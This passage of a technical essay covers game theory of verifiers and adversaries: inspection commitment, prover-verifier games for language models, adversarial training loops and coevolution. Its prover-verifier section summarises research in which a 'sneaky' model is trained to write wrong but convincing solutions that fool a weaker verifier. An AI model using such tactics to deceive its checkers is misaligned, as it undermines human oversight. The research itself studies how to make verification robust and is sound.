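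A verifier can also stop the loop by announcing a policy in advance and keeping to it, having worked out how the adversary will reply. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side leads and the other follows. An auditor who commits to reading set A makes the next fraud easy, but one who commits to a random draw catches a third of frauds, as in equilibrium, because revealing the odds of an optimal mixture doesn't help the adversary in a zero-sum game.

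In games that are not zero-sum, commitment can eliminate cheating. If the Munich operator announces that it will check slightly more than 5 per cent of passengers, paying becomes their best response, and dodging falls from 2.5 per cent to zero. The operator's average income stays close to the mixed equilibrium's €2.925 per passenger, because fines had made up for the missing fares. An arms inspector gains more from commitment, because a violation does harm even when it is detected. Von Stengel finds that an inspector who commits to the random schedule that would be optimal without commitment gets a higher payoff, because the other party then complies as long as inspections remain.

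For tests that raise false alarms, Avenhaus lets the inspector announce how sensitive the test will be. A more sensitive test misses fewer violations but accuses more innocent states. The inspector's best choice is the lowest false-alarm rate at which the state has nothing to gain by violating the treaty, and in equilibrium the state then complies. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes this kind of leadership as a natural fit for inspection. It requires a credible promise, because once everyone pays, the train operator is again tempted to save €1.50 per check, and passengers who expect it to cut checks will start dodging fares again.

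### Who moves first in a prover–verifier game

Prover–verifier games apply these ideas to training neural networks. A powerful prover argues for an answer, and a weaker verifier decides whether to accept it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version in which the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, while the prover earns reward for getting a "yes" whatever the truth. When the correct answer is yes, both earn reward for the same answer, so the game is not zero-sum.

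Anil and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on who chooses a strategy first, assuming a sound and complete check is available to the verifier.

| Who chooses first | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Every equilibrium is sound and complete |
| Both at once | Sound and complete strategies are an equilibrium, but there can be bad equilibria too |
| Prover | Equilibria can be useless, because the prover avoids giving information |

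These results apply when both sides choose their strategies before they see the question. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses, the analysis fails, because "always give the right answer to this question" counts as a solution.

In one of their examples, the input is 0 or 1, and the verifier has to say whether it is 1 without seeing it. The prover can send a token that is available only when the input is 1, another that is available only when it is 0, or one of several blank tokens that are always available. If the verifier commits to saying yes only to the first token, the prover's best response is to send that token whenever it can, and every answer is correct.

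If the verifier and prover choose their strategies at the same time, the verifier may ignore the prover, and the prover then gains nothing by sending anything useful. Neither can fix this alone, so Anil and colleagues call it a coordination problem.

If the prover chooses first, it can expect the verifier to learn to interpret whatever it sends. If it sends the proof token whenever the input is 1, the verifier learns that any other token means 0 and answers no to it with near certainty. The prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability of a yes, so these answers make its loss very large. If the prover always sends blanks, the verifier can only guess, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, on every question. With this loss function, the prover therefore does better by sending blanks. A prover scored only on the proportion of yes answers would get 50 per cent either way and would have no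 reason to hide the proof.

In their experiments, Anil and colleagues let the two networks take turns making small improvements instead of imposing an order of play, because calculating how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. To test whether the resulting verifier could have moved first, they froze it and kept training the prover against it, which estimates its exploitability. In one task, the verifier had to find the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image, although it could see only part of the image at a time. The prover learned to send the location of the plus. Even when an optimiser searched directly for deceptive messages, 99 per cent of the verifier's yes answers were correct. For a verifier trained with a prover that was always honest, that figure fell to zero.

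This task has a reliable check that takes little effort, because looking in the right place is enough to answer the question. Going first does not create such a check. For example, an auditor who can read only one of three sets of accounts, with no help from the company, still catches only a third of frauds.

### Alternating verifiers with helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the idea to language models that solve school maths problems. Their verifier is a smaller model that scores how convincing a solution is. A single prover model is prompted to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns a reward for correct and convincing solutions in the helpful role, and for wrong and convincing solutions in the sneaky role. Each round trains a verifier on solutions whose correctness is known, then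 trains the prover against that verifier.

This training procedure resembles alternating best responses, except that each new verifier trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Every verifier starts from the same initial weights, so it inherits nothing from its predecessor that it could forget. It can still learn too little about an old prover's tricks, because the number of training solutions per problem stays constant and each old prover supplies a smaller share of them as the rounds go on.

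To measure progress, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers from scratch against the verifier of each round and counted how many training steps the provers needed to fool it. The number rose over five rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's training compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. When the verifier had a thousandth, two of the three kinds of attack kept succeeding until round 4.

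Attacks became harder from round to round, which is evidence against a simple loop like the audit game, where moving the fraud to other accounts is equally easy in every round. This evidence is weaker for the verifier with a thousandth of the compute, because the researchers chose its mixture of old and new solutions partly by checking whether robustness rose from round to round. They would have been less likely to settle on a mixture that produced a loop.

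The tests also did not check whether the sneaky prover from round 1 could fool the verifier from round 4, which is the kind of comparison where a loop would be most visible. They used either new attackers or helpful provers from the same round as the verifier. Later verifiers trained on the round 1 prover's solutions, so they probably resist it better than a verifier trained only on the latest prover would, but this is a guess.

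Several of their other results might reflect a verifier that gains one check and loses another:

- With a different reward, which put being correct or incorrect ahead of being convincing, the number of steps needed to fool the verifier fell from round 1 to round 3 and rose again from round 5.
- When the prover had no assigned role and earned its reward only for being convincing, one size of verifier became less robust in some later rounds. Resistance to other kinds of attack improved only some of the time.
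- Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest another explanation for the first result. The helpful and sneaky solutions may have differed so much in style that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of checking the maths. They tested how easily a very small classifier could tell the two apart. Under the main reward, it did so almost perfectly at the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. Under the alternative reward, the two stayed easy to tell apart throughout.

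Reliance on style could also cause a loop if each new sneaky prover changes its style and each new verifier learns to recognise the change. But the classifier measured only how far the solutions differed. None of these results shows an old trick working again after an earlier verifier had learned to reject it, so limited capacity is still only a possible cause of loops here.

The training also differs from the theory behind it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that their game has the desired equilibria when the verifier moves first and anticipates the prover's reply. Their proof allows the verifier to be a perfect judge, which a small model is not. In training, each verifier learns from existing provers, so it is prepared for the next prover only to the extent that it resembles earlier ones.

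### Fixed verifiers and separate translators

Later work has tried to avoid some of these difficulties. In the self-proving models of Amit and colleagues (2025), which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises, people write the verifier by hand and keep it fixed, and the model has to convince it of each answer. Because only the model learns, the two cannot keep adapting to each other. The verifier must be sound against every prover, while the model only has to convince it on average across a range of questions. The hard part is then writing a sound verifier, which is easier for some mathematical problems than for open-ended arguments. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) study in theory when the equilibria of games between trained provers and verifiers amount to valid proof systems.

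In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) keep a learned verifier but reduce the accuracy lost by making solutions checkable. A prover that has to write solutions a weak verifier can follow tends to get fewer answers right. They note that accuracy was about 60 per cent in Kirchner and colleagues' work, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. This loss resembles the cost of checking tickets because it gives developers a reason to drop the check when nothing seems to be going wrong.

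Kim and Lee address this by training one model to find the answer and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form the verifier can check. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for a wrong answer. On school maths problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.3 per cent for an ordinary prover–verifier game. Kim and Lee caution that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference.

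They too train each verifier on solutions from all earlier rounds, but they give each round twice the weight of the one before. After ten rounds, the initial solutions would make up about 0.05 per cent of the mixture, compared with 9 per cent if all rounds had equal weight, so old tricks might become useful again sooner. Their results cover only two rounds, in which the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the second verifier than the first. Even the shortest cycle needs a third round, because the adversary has to switch to a second trick before it can return to the first.

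## Can adversarial training loop even when a robust defence exists?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into classes. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In adversarial training, the standard defence, the trainer repeatedly finds the changes to the training images that do the most damage to the current classifier, then retrains it on the changed images. If both steps run to completion, this is alternating best responses, with sets of changes as the attacks and classifiers as the defences.

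Alternating best responses can fail to reach a saddle point even in a three-by-three table. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training can also fail to reach one, in a game simple enough to work through by hand.

### The linear game

Each example has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and a list of numerical features x₁, …, x_d. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature i has mean yμᵢ, so its means in the two classes are mirror images. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total. The defender chooses the weights to minimise the average of

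max(0, 1 − y(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d))

plus a penalty of (λ/2)(w₁² + … + w_d²), which discourages large weights. The first term, the hinge loss, is zero when the total has the right sign and a size of at least 1. It grows steadily as the total moves in the wrong direction.

The attacker wants the same quantity to be high, so the game is zero-sum. The attacker can change every feature of every example by up to ε, the perturbation budget. The most damaging change to feature i is −yε if its weight is positive and +yε if its weight is negative. This change depends only on the label and the sign of the weight, so the attack shifts every example in a class by the same amount.

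Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if the size of its mean is no larger than ε. The attacker can then move its mean to zero or past it. Take a feature with mean 0.01 in the class y = 1, and let ε be 0.02. (The other class is the mirror image.)

| Current weight | Shift | Mean after the attack | Retrained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | Negative |
| Negative | +0.02 | 0.03 | Positive |

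Each attack starts from the original data, so the second attack produces a mean of 0.03. The attacker responds to the positive weight by repeating the first attack, and the weight turns negative again. For a robust feature with mean 0.05, the attacked mean would be 0.03 or 0.07, so training would not need to change the weight's sign.

### Why training does not settle

By the general theorem, a nonzero weight on a non-robust feature either becomes zero or changes sign in the next round. Since the weight may become zero, training could still converge. To rule this out, Balcan and colleagues consider data with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and the attack is too small to change its sign. The weak features have positive means below ε.

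The weak features are much more informative together than separately. If there are 2,000 of them, each with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01, their sum has mean 20 and a standard deviation of about 0.45, so its sign almost always identifies the label. The reliable feature with p = 0.7 is right only 70 per cent of the time.

The attack reverses this information without destroying it. When every mean moves from 0.01 to −0.01, the signal is as strong as before, with the opposite sign. When the means move to 0.03, it is three times as strong. Retraining therefore keeps putting weight on the weak features. Balcan and colleagues prove that if ε is more than twice each weak mean, and there are enough weak features and a large enough λ, these features always hold at least the following share of the sum of squared weights:

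(1 − ε)² / [(1 − ε)² + Σ(μⱼ + ε)²],

where the sum runs over the weak features. They also show that the weights as a whole do not shrink to zero. Since a weight that changes sign must move by at least its own size, the classifier has to change by some minimum amount in every round, and so it never converges.

In this game, if adversarial training doesn't converge, it must enter an exact loop, as it would in a game with a finite payoff table. The attack can only shift each feature up, down or not at all, so there are finitely many attacks, and each has exactly one best classifier.

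### The equilibrium that training misses

The game nevertheless has a pure equilibrium, in which the attacker shifts robust features towards the other class by the full ε but shifts each non-robust feature only far enough to make its mean zero. A feature with mean zero in both classes doesn't help a linear classifier, and any weight on it adds to the penalty, so its best weight is zero. With zero weight, changes to the feature don't affect the loss, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting it further. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the game has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features.

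A small table shows why training never reaches this pair. It covers one feature with mean 0.01, allows only three weights, and sets λ to 0.004. Each entry is the change in loss, in thousandths, compared with ignoring the feature, for examples whose hinge loss stays above zero.

| Mean after the attack | Weight 1 | Weight 0 | Weight −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 (full shift down) | 12 | 0 | −8 |
| 0 (cancelled) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
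| 0.01 (left alone) | −8 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.03 (full shift up) | −28 | 0 | 32 |

The saddle point is the cell where the attacker cancels the feature and the defender gives it zero weight. But against a weight of 1, cancelling adds only 2 to the loss while the full shift adds 12, so an attacker who maximises the loss never just cancels. The defender's best response to the full shift down is a weight of −1, with zero second best.

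Starting at the equilibrium classifier would not prevent the loop either. That classifier gives the feature a weight of zero, so all the attacks are equally effective, and Balcan and colleagues' formula for the attack leaves the feature unchanged. Its mean is 0.01 again, so retraining gives it a positive weight and the loop begins. The saddle point in the earlier three-by-three table was more stable, because play that reached it would have stayed there.

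### Direct minimax training

The defender can avoid the loop by judging each set of weights by its worst case. In the linear game there is a formula for the most damaging attack, so we can put it straight into the hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − y(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d) + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)).

Minimising the average of this expression plus the penalty is direct minimax training, which Balcan and colleagues call optimal adversarial training. They prove that the best weight for every non-robust feature is zero. Such a feature adds at most |μᵢ||wᵢ| to the average score in the right direction, while the attacker can subtract ε|wᵢ|, which is at least as much. In the small table, the defender compares the highest entry in each column (12, 0 and 32) and chooses the middle column because its highest entry is the lowest. A verifier that moves first and works out in advance how the adversary will reply uses the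 same remedy.

### What happened in the experiments

Balcan and colleagues tested both methods on artificial data with 2,000 features, p = 0.7, ε = 0.02, and the means and standard deviation given above. Robust accuracy is the share of examples the classifier gets right no matter which permitted change the attacker makes.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating training | 100% | 0% |
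| Direct minimax training | 70% | 70% |

The model trained directly on the minimax objective relied mainly on the reliable feature and matched that feature's accuracy of 70 per cent. With alternating training, the model's weights kept changing from round to round, but it was always perfect on ordinary data and useless under attack.

A rough calculation shows how accuracy can stay constant while the weights loop. Suppose half the weak features start with positive weights and half with negative ones. The attack moves the first half's means to −0.01 and the second half's to 0.03, and retraining gives them weights in roughly the same proportions, say −1 and 3. On unchanged data from the class y = 1, the total then averages 1,000 × 3 × 0.01 − 1,000 × 1 × 0.01 = 20, with a standard deviation of about 1, so almost every prediction is right. A new attack lowers the total by 0.02 × 4,000 = 80, to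 −60, so almost every prediction is wrong. In the next round the two halves swap weights, and accuracy on both unchanged and attacked data stays the same. Balcan and colleagues found larger positive weights than negative ones, as this calculation predicts.

This experiment's settings fall just outside the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires a budget of more than twice the weak means, but the budget here is exactly twice, and p = 0.7 is above the limit that the theorem's formula gives for these numbers. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so training may fail to settle in more cases than the proof covers.

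The second experiment trained a linear classifier to distinguish 0 from 1 in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The attacker could change the brightness of each pixel by up to 64/255, about a quarter of the full range. At round 10, robust accuracy was around 80 per cent with direct minimax training and 20 per cent with alternation. Alternation also changed the weights almost three times as much per round. With a budget of 96/255, robust accuracy was about 50 per cent with minimax training and zero with alternation, and at 128/255 it was zero with both. Pixels are not independent features, so the gap between the methods does not depend on features being independent. But the large weight changes could also come from noisy training, and we can't tell from their size whether the weights returned to earlier values.

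These MNIST models were trained with five gradient steps per round, each a small adjustment of the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With only one step per round, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues call this surprising, but it follows mathematically in a linear model. A small enough change in the weights doesn't change their signs, so the best attack stays the same. One step against a fixed attack is therefore the same as one step of direct minimax training.

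Alternation's robust accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points with a second step and by almost 20 in total with a third. Alternation therefore does worse well before the defender's replies become the exact best responses that the proof assumes.

### Do games of adversarial examples have pure equilibria?

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) appears to contradict the result for the linear game. It proves that no pure equilibrium exists when neither the classifier nor the attacker randomises. As in the linear game, the attacker can move each example by up to ε, but here it incurs a penalty that depends on either how many examples it moves or how far it moves them.

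Such an attacker moves only the examples close enough to the decision boundary, the line between the two predictions, to cross it. If the penalty depends on the number of examples moved, the attacker moves those near the boundary on each side to the opposite side. The defender's best response is to swap the predictions in the strips on either side of the boundary, and the old attack is then no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can never produce a perfect defence, because a different attack will always work better against the retrained classifier.

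Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that without the penalty there can be a pure equilibrium. In their example, two classes form overlapping bell curves on a line. The attacker moves every example towards the boundary by the full ε, including those too far away to cross it. Both curves shift inwards, and the best boundary stays where it was. They consider this equilibrium pathological, since it would require an attacker to alter every image that a self-driving car's camera might receive, even when the alteration achieves nothing.

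*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that pure equilibria are not limited to the bell curves. Pydi and Jog study two classes, count errors instead of using the hinge loss, and let the classifier divide the input space in any way. In this setting, a pure equilibrium always exists if the attacker faces a limit on distance but no penalty. They attribute the conflict with Pinot and colleagues to the penalty, and Balcan and colleagues also distinguish between a limit and a penalty.

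Without a penalty for making changes, the attacker is indifferent to changes that don't affect the current classifier, but the equilibrium can depend on them. In the linear game, the attacker has to cancel features that have no weight. If changing these features were penalised, the attacker would stop, and the defender would start using them again. That equilibrium would disappear, though another might replace it, with a weight just small enough that the feature isn't worth attacking.

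The version with a penalty is more realistic when the attacker is a real intruder, who may have to limit queries or avoid detection. A developer who generates attacks for training has no such reason to spare any images, and standard adversarial training has no penalty.

Restricting the defender's choice of classifiers can also remove a pure equilibrium. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line, with no penalty. Half the data points are negative and lie at 0. The other half are positive and lie at −1 or 1 with equal probability. The attacker can move each point by up to 1. One of the defender's two classifiers predicts "positive" only below −½, and the other only above ½.

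The attacker does best by moving all the positive examples to 0, where both classifiers misclassify them, and moving the negative examples to one side or the other. The table gives the resulting error rates.

| | Positive below −½ | Positive above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Move negative examples to −1 | 100% | 50% |
| Move negative examples to 1 | 50% | 100% |

This is a matching-pennies block. A defender who chooses between the two classifiers at random limits the error rate to 75 per cent. But if the defender can also use a classifier that always predicts "positive", the error rate is 50 per cent under every attack. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can move every example to 0, where the classes look identical. The enlarged game has a pure equilibrium, as Pydi and Jog's theorem requires.

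Meunier and colleagues prove that if both sides can randomise and the loss meets some mild conditions, at least an approximate equilibrium always exists. They also show that randomising gives the defender no advantage if the loss is a convex function of the classifier's parameters (one that never curves downwards) and the average of any two allowed sets of parameters is also allowed. The hinge loss with unrestricted weights meets both conditions, which is consistent with the linear game having a pure equilibrium. A count of errors isn't convex, because it jumps whenever a prediction changes.

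It is less clear how much randomising helps with real images. Pinot and colleagues compared a random mixture of two neural networks with a single adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under one strong attack, the mixture classified 55 per cent of images correctly, compared with 42 per cent for the single network. On unchanged images, the mixture was slightly worse, at 80 per cent against 83. Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures in a different way, tested them with different attacks, and gained a little over 1 percentage point. A better attack on mixtures could reduce either gain.

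### From linear models to neural networks

The proof that adversarial training can loop does not carry over directly to neural networks, which can use more than the mean of a feature. If a feature has the same mean in both classes but a wider spread in one, a network might be able to use it even though a linear classifier cannot, so an attack that cancels the mean might not hide the label. There is also no simple formula for the worst attack on a network, so developers can only approximate direct minimax training.

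Ordinary adversarial training may already be close to the one-step version of the MNIST experiment. In the procedure that Meunier and colleagues describe, the trainer computes a new attack for each small batch of images and then takes a single gradient step. If the attack is nearly the worst possible, this resembles the one-step version more than an exchange of complete best responses.

Some recent results on networks look more like steady progress than a loop. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) proves for one model of the data that, if every training example is learnable, adversarial training reaches a low robust error and the weight on the true signal never falls. This partly agrees with the linear game, where only the weights on non-robust features have to change sign. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks systematically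 drop non-robust features, as the equilibrium classifier does. It suggests that these features raise the loss when an attack flips them and also interfere with the features the network keeps. Neither result shows whether a network would loop if the trainer fitted it completely to each attack before computing the next.

Fitting the current attack too closely can also cause robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls as training continues. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains this as a game between attacker and trainer, which stays balanced while the trainer is too weak to memorise non-robust features. Once the trainer takes smaller gradient steps, the network can memorise these features, which creates shortcuts for later attacks. Here too, a stronger reply by the defender reduces robustness, but training does not return to an earlier classifier. *Algorithms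 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that adversarial training should not be a zero-sum game, and derives an algorithm that avoids robust overfitting.

A matching-pennies pattern can also arise when defenders choose among networks that are already trained. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. In these attacks, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on a substitute network and then uses them against a target it cannot inspect. The attacks worked better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended substitutes reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended targets, even the worst defended substitute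 reduced accuracy by 4.6 points more than the undefended ones did.

In these figures, the attacker's best choice depends on the defender's. A loop also requires the defender to prefer an undefended network when the attacker uses a defended substitute. Fenaux and colleagues find that revealing whether the target is defended can make it less secure. In a zero-sum game, a defender with a saddle-point strategy loses nothing by revealing it, so at least some of their games have no saddle point.

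## How can a loop be told from a climb or from noise?

When an attacker and a defender train in turn, the easiest measurement is how well each newly trained side does against its current opponent. The attacker's success rate jumps when a new attack appears and falls when a new defence stops it. This saw-tooth curve could appear because both sides keep improving, because both keep returning to old strategies, or because training results vary from run to run.

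### Why the current opponent is a poor yardstick

The three-by-three table that cycled produces such a curve, alternating between 90 and 10 per cent, although neither side ever improves. A ladder produces the same curve if each attack succeeds 90 per cent of the time against every defence up to its own round, and each defence cuts the success rate of every attack from earlier rounds to 10 per cent. Both sides then improve without limit.

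Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. Faster foxes may not catch more rabbits if the rabbits have also become faster. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, conclude that plots of success against current opponents over time are effectively meaningless, because the opponents change in every generation.

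### Playing every round against every other

We can fix the standard by saving the strategies from every round and playing each attacker against each defender. Let a(t) be the attack trained against defence d(t), and let d(t+1) be the defence trained against a(t). The cross-play table contains the success rate S of every saved attack against every saved defence. To summarise it, we can average the results by the number of rounds k between the two:

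G(k) = average over t of S(a(t), d(t+k)).

The next table shows G(k) for the ladder, the three-by-three loop, and pure noise, in which training always produces a strategy that beats the current opponent but is otherwise random.

| Defence's round relative to the attack's | Climb | Loop | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 earlier | 90 | 90 | about 50 |
| 2 earlier | 90 | 10 | about 50 |
| 1 earlier | 90 | 50 | about 50 |
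| Same round | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 later | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 later | 10 | 50 | about 50 |
| 3 later | 10 | 90 | about 50 |

The saw-tooth curve uses only the rows for the same round and one round later, where a climb, a loop and noise all look the same. The other rows show the difference. In a climb, later strategies beat all earlier opponents. In a loop, an attack that a defence has stopped works again a few rounds later. With noise, the opponent's age makes no difference beyond chance, except in pairs that trained against each other.

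Both halves of the table matter because one side may make lasting progress while the other does not. For example, an attacker may keep all its old attacks while a defender with less capacity forgets how to stop them. New attacks would then beat all earlier defences, which looks like a climb, but old attacks would also work again on later defences.

A climb through the saved rounds may also be part of a larger loop. In the disc game, an agent beats everyone less than half a turn behind it. A learner that advances 10 degrees a round would beat all its predecessors through round 18, tie with the first in round 19 and lose to it in round 20. A table of the first 15 rounds would show a perfect climb even though the game is entirely cyclic. Simione and Nolfi (2019) call progress against old opponents historical and progress against new ones global. A cross-play table can establish only historical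 progress.

### Bands and tartan

Cliff and Miller introduced this comparison in 1995, while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After each run, they played the best individual of every generation against the best opponent from each generation up to that one, and drew the results as a shaded grid. They expected steady progress to produce a smooth gradient and cycling to produce diagonal bands.

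Cartlidge and Bullock tested these expectations by evolving two populations that played rock-paper-scissors against each other for 256 generations. In the first version, each player's genes set its probabilities of choosing rock, paper and scissors. The populations completed a cycle about every 40 generations, and diagonal bands appeared in the image, especially after the researchers smoothed it.

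In the second version, each player was a small program whose next move could depend on the opponent's last one. Mutations tended to change a player's behaviour abruptly or not at all. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the grid became a patchwork of rectangles that Cartlidge and Bullock call tartan. For the third version, they kept the programs but let players reproduce at random, regardless of their scores. The populations drifted without responding to each other, and the grid again looked like tartan.

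Regular bands seem to be rare in practice. Among 22 published grids, Cartlidge and Bullock counted ten tartan patterns, eight that showed progress, four that showed no progress, and none with regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan patterns as evidence of cycling, but the third version shows that this inference is unsafe.

Averaging by the gap between rounds has a similar weakness. If a loop takes three rounds on one lap and five on the next, its peaks fall at different gaps and partly cancel. The order of events can still reveal the loop. Cartlidge and Bullock marked each generation in which the best player in population B mostly chose rock, or the best in population A mostly chose paper. In the irregular loop, B's rock was always followed by A's paper, though on two of the eight occasions when A reached paper, B had not chosen rock first. Under random drift, they found no such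 sequence, and the state of one population did not help to predict the other's.

### Testing bacteria against viruses from other times

Biologists can make the same comparison with living organisms. Many bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called phages, survive freezing, so researchers can store samples throughout an experiment, then expose the bacteria from one date to phages from their past, present and future. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that this time-shift experiment makes one side's change visible by holding the other fixed in time. Bacteria and phages from the same date may show little change, however fast both evolve, if each adaptation by one side offsets an adaptation by the other.

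Biologists call a climb an arms race. The main alternative is fluctuating selection, in which common types are at a disadvantage because their opponents have adapted to them. According to *Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum*, a steady rise in infectivity or resistance from past to future indicates an arms race, while a peak or trough along the way indicates fluctuating selection.

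*Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* gives an example of a climb. The probability that phages infected bacteria was 0.05 per cent for phages from day 4, 0.4 per cent for those from day 8 and 1.5 per cent for those from day 12. Infectivity rose against bacteria from every date tested, although the increase between days 8 and 12 was not statistically significant on its own.

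*Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales* reports that phages on horse chestnut leaves, by contrast, were best at infecting bacteria from the recent past and worse at infecting bacteria from four months earlier. This rules out a simple climb, because the phages had become worse at infecting older bacteria. It does not by itself establish a loop, because phages that kept moving on to new kinds of bacteria and never met the old kinds again would show the same decline. A loop would also require old types of bacteria or phage to become successful again.

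### Two models of infection

The matching-alleles model is one of two simple models geneticists use to describe which phages can infect which bacteria. In this model, a phage infects only bacteria of the corresponding type. Any two phage types and the two bacterial types they infect therefore form a matching-pennies game, in which improving replies can loop.

In the gene-for-gene model, bacteria carry resistance genes and phages carry genes that overcome them. A phage infects a bacterium if it can overcome every resistance gene the bacterium has. In the two-gene infection table below, 1 marks a successful infection.

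| Resistance the phage overcomes | Bacterium has none | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gene 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

This table is nested except that the two phages that overcome one gene each form a matching-pennies block with the bacteria that have one gene each. If bacteria and phages always acquire the first gene before the second, the third row and the third column of results disappear, and the table is fully nested. *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* notes that researchers usually associate gene-for-gene infection with arms races and matching alleles with Red Queen dynamics.

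A nested infection table can still produce a loop if breadth carries a penalty. Suppose an infection adds 1 to the phage's payoff and subtracts 1 from the bacterium's, while a resistance gene, or the ability to overcome it, subtracts 0.1 from its owner's payoff. Each table cell gives the phage's payoff first, then the bacterium's.

| | Bacterium without resistance | Bacterium with resistance |
|---|---|---|
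| Phage without the counter | 1, −1 | 0, −0.1 |
| Phage with the counter | 0.9, −1 | 0.9, −1.1 |

Bacteria first gain from resistance, and phages then gain from the counter to it. Once phages have the counter, resistance is useless, so bacteria gain 0.1 by losing it. The counter is then useless too, so phages gain 0.1 by losing it. This is the same four-step loop as between fare dodgers and ticket inspectors. A table of who infects whom would not show the loop, because it leaves out the gains from losing a trait.

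### When an arms race gives way

Trade-offs of this kind may explain why some arms races slow down. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) tracked the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages, using infection tests and changes in a phage gene involved in infectivity. The arms race typical of short experiments slowed over time, while fluctuating selection continued and became more important. The proposed reason is that the fitness penalty grew as phages could infect, or bacteria could resist, more opponents. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes a sixty-round study of the same pair, in which the early rounds alone would have looked like a climb.

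During the fluctuation in the *Pseudomonas* populations, selection may have favored a succession of types that were similar in breadth but succeeded against different opponents. In the cost table's loop, by contrast, both sides move between narrow and broad types. Costs could produce either pattern. Telling them apart requires testing individual strains, because a population's average infectivity could stay level if successive types are similar in breadth.

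Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues found in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution* that more nutrients reduced fluctuating selection between bacteria and phages. This may be because organisms with plenty of food can better sustain broad resistance or infectivity.

Some contests end before a loop or a climb can develop. Early experiments with *Escherichia coli* found only half a cycle to one and a half cycles of bacterial resistance and phage counter-adaptation, according to *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*. The cycles ended when the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage could not overcome, in effect a universal defence against the available phages.

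### How nested are real infection tables?

In *Statistical structure of host–phage interactions* (2011), Flores, Meyer and colleagues looked for these patterns in 38 published infection tables, which cover about 12,000 individual tests according to Georgia Tech's *Meta-Analysis Reveals Patterns of Bacteria-Virus Infection Networks*. They compared each table with random ones to see whether it was unusually nested or unusually modular. A modular table splits into groups of phages and bacteria, with few infections between groups.

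Flores García (2014) reports in *Phage–Bacteria Infection Networks* that 27 of the 38 tables were significantly nested and none was significantly less nested than chance. Only six were significantly modular, while 20 were significantly less modular than chance. Excluding bacteria that no phage infected and phages that infected nothing had little effect on the nested count, which fell to 26, and raised the modular count to nine.

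These results favour a ranking of phages and bacteria over one-to-one matching, but they do not exclude loops. "Significantly nested" means more nested than a random table, while the proof that loops are impossible requires perfect nesting. In a perfectly nested ten-by-ten table, the weakest attack beats only the weakest defence, the next beats the two weakest, and so on up to ten. Changing one of the 100 results, so that the weakest attack also beats the strongest defence, creates 36 matching-pennies blocks.

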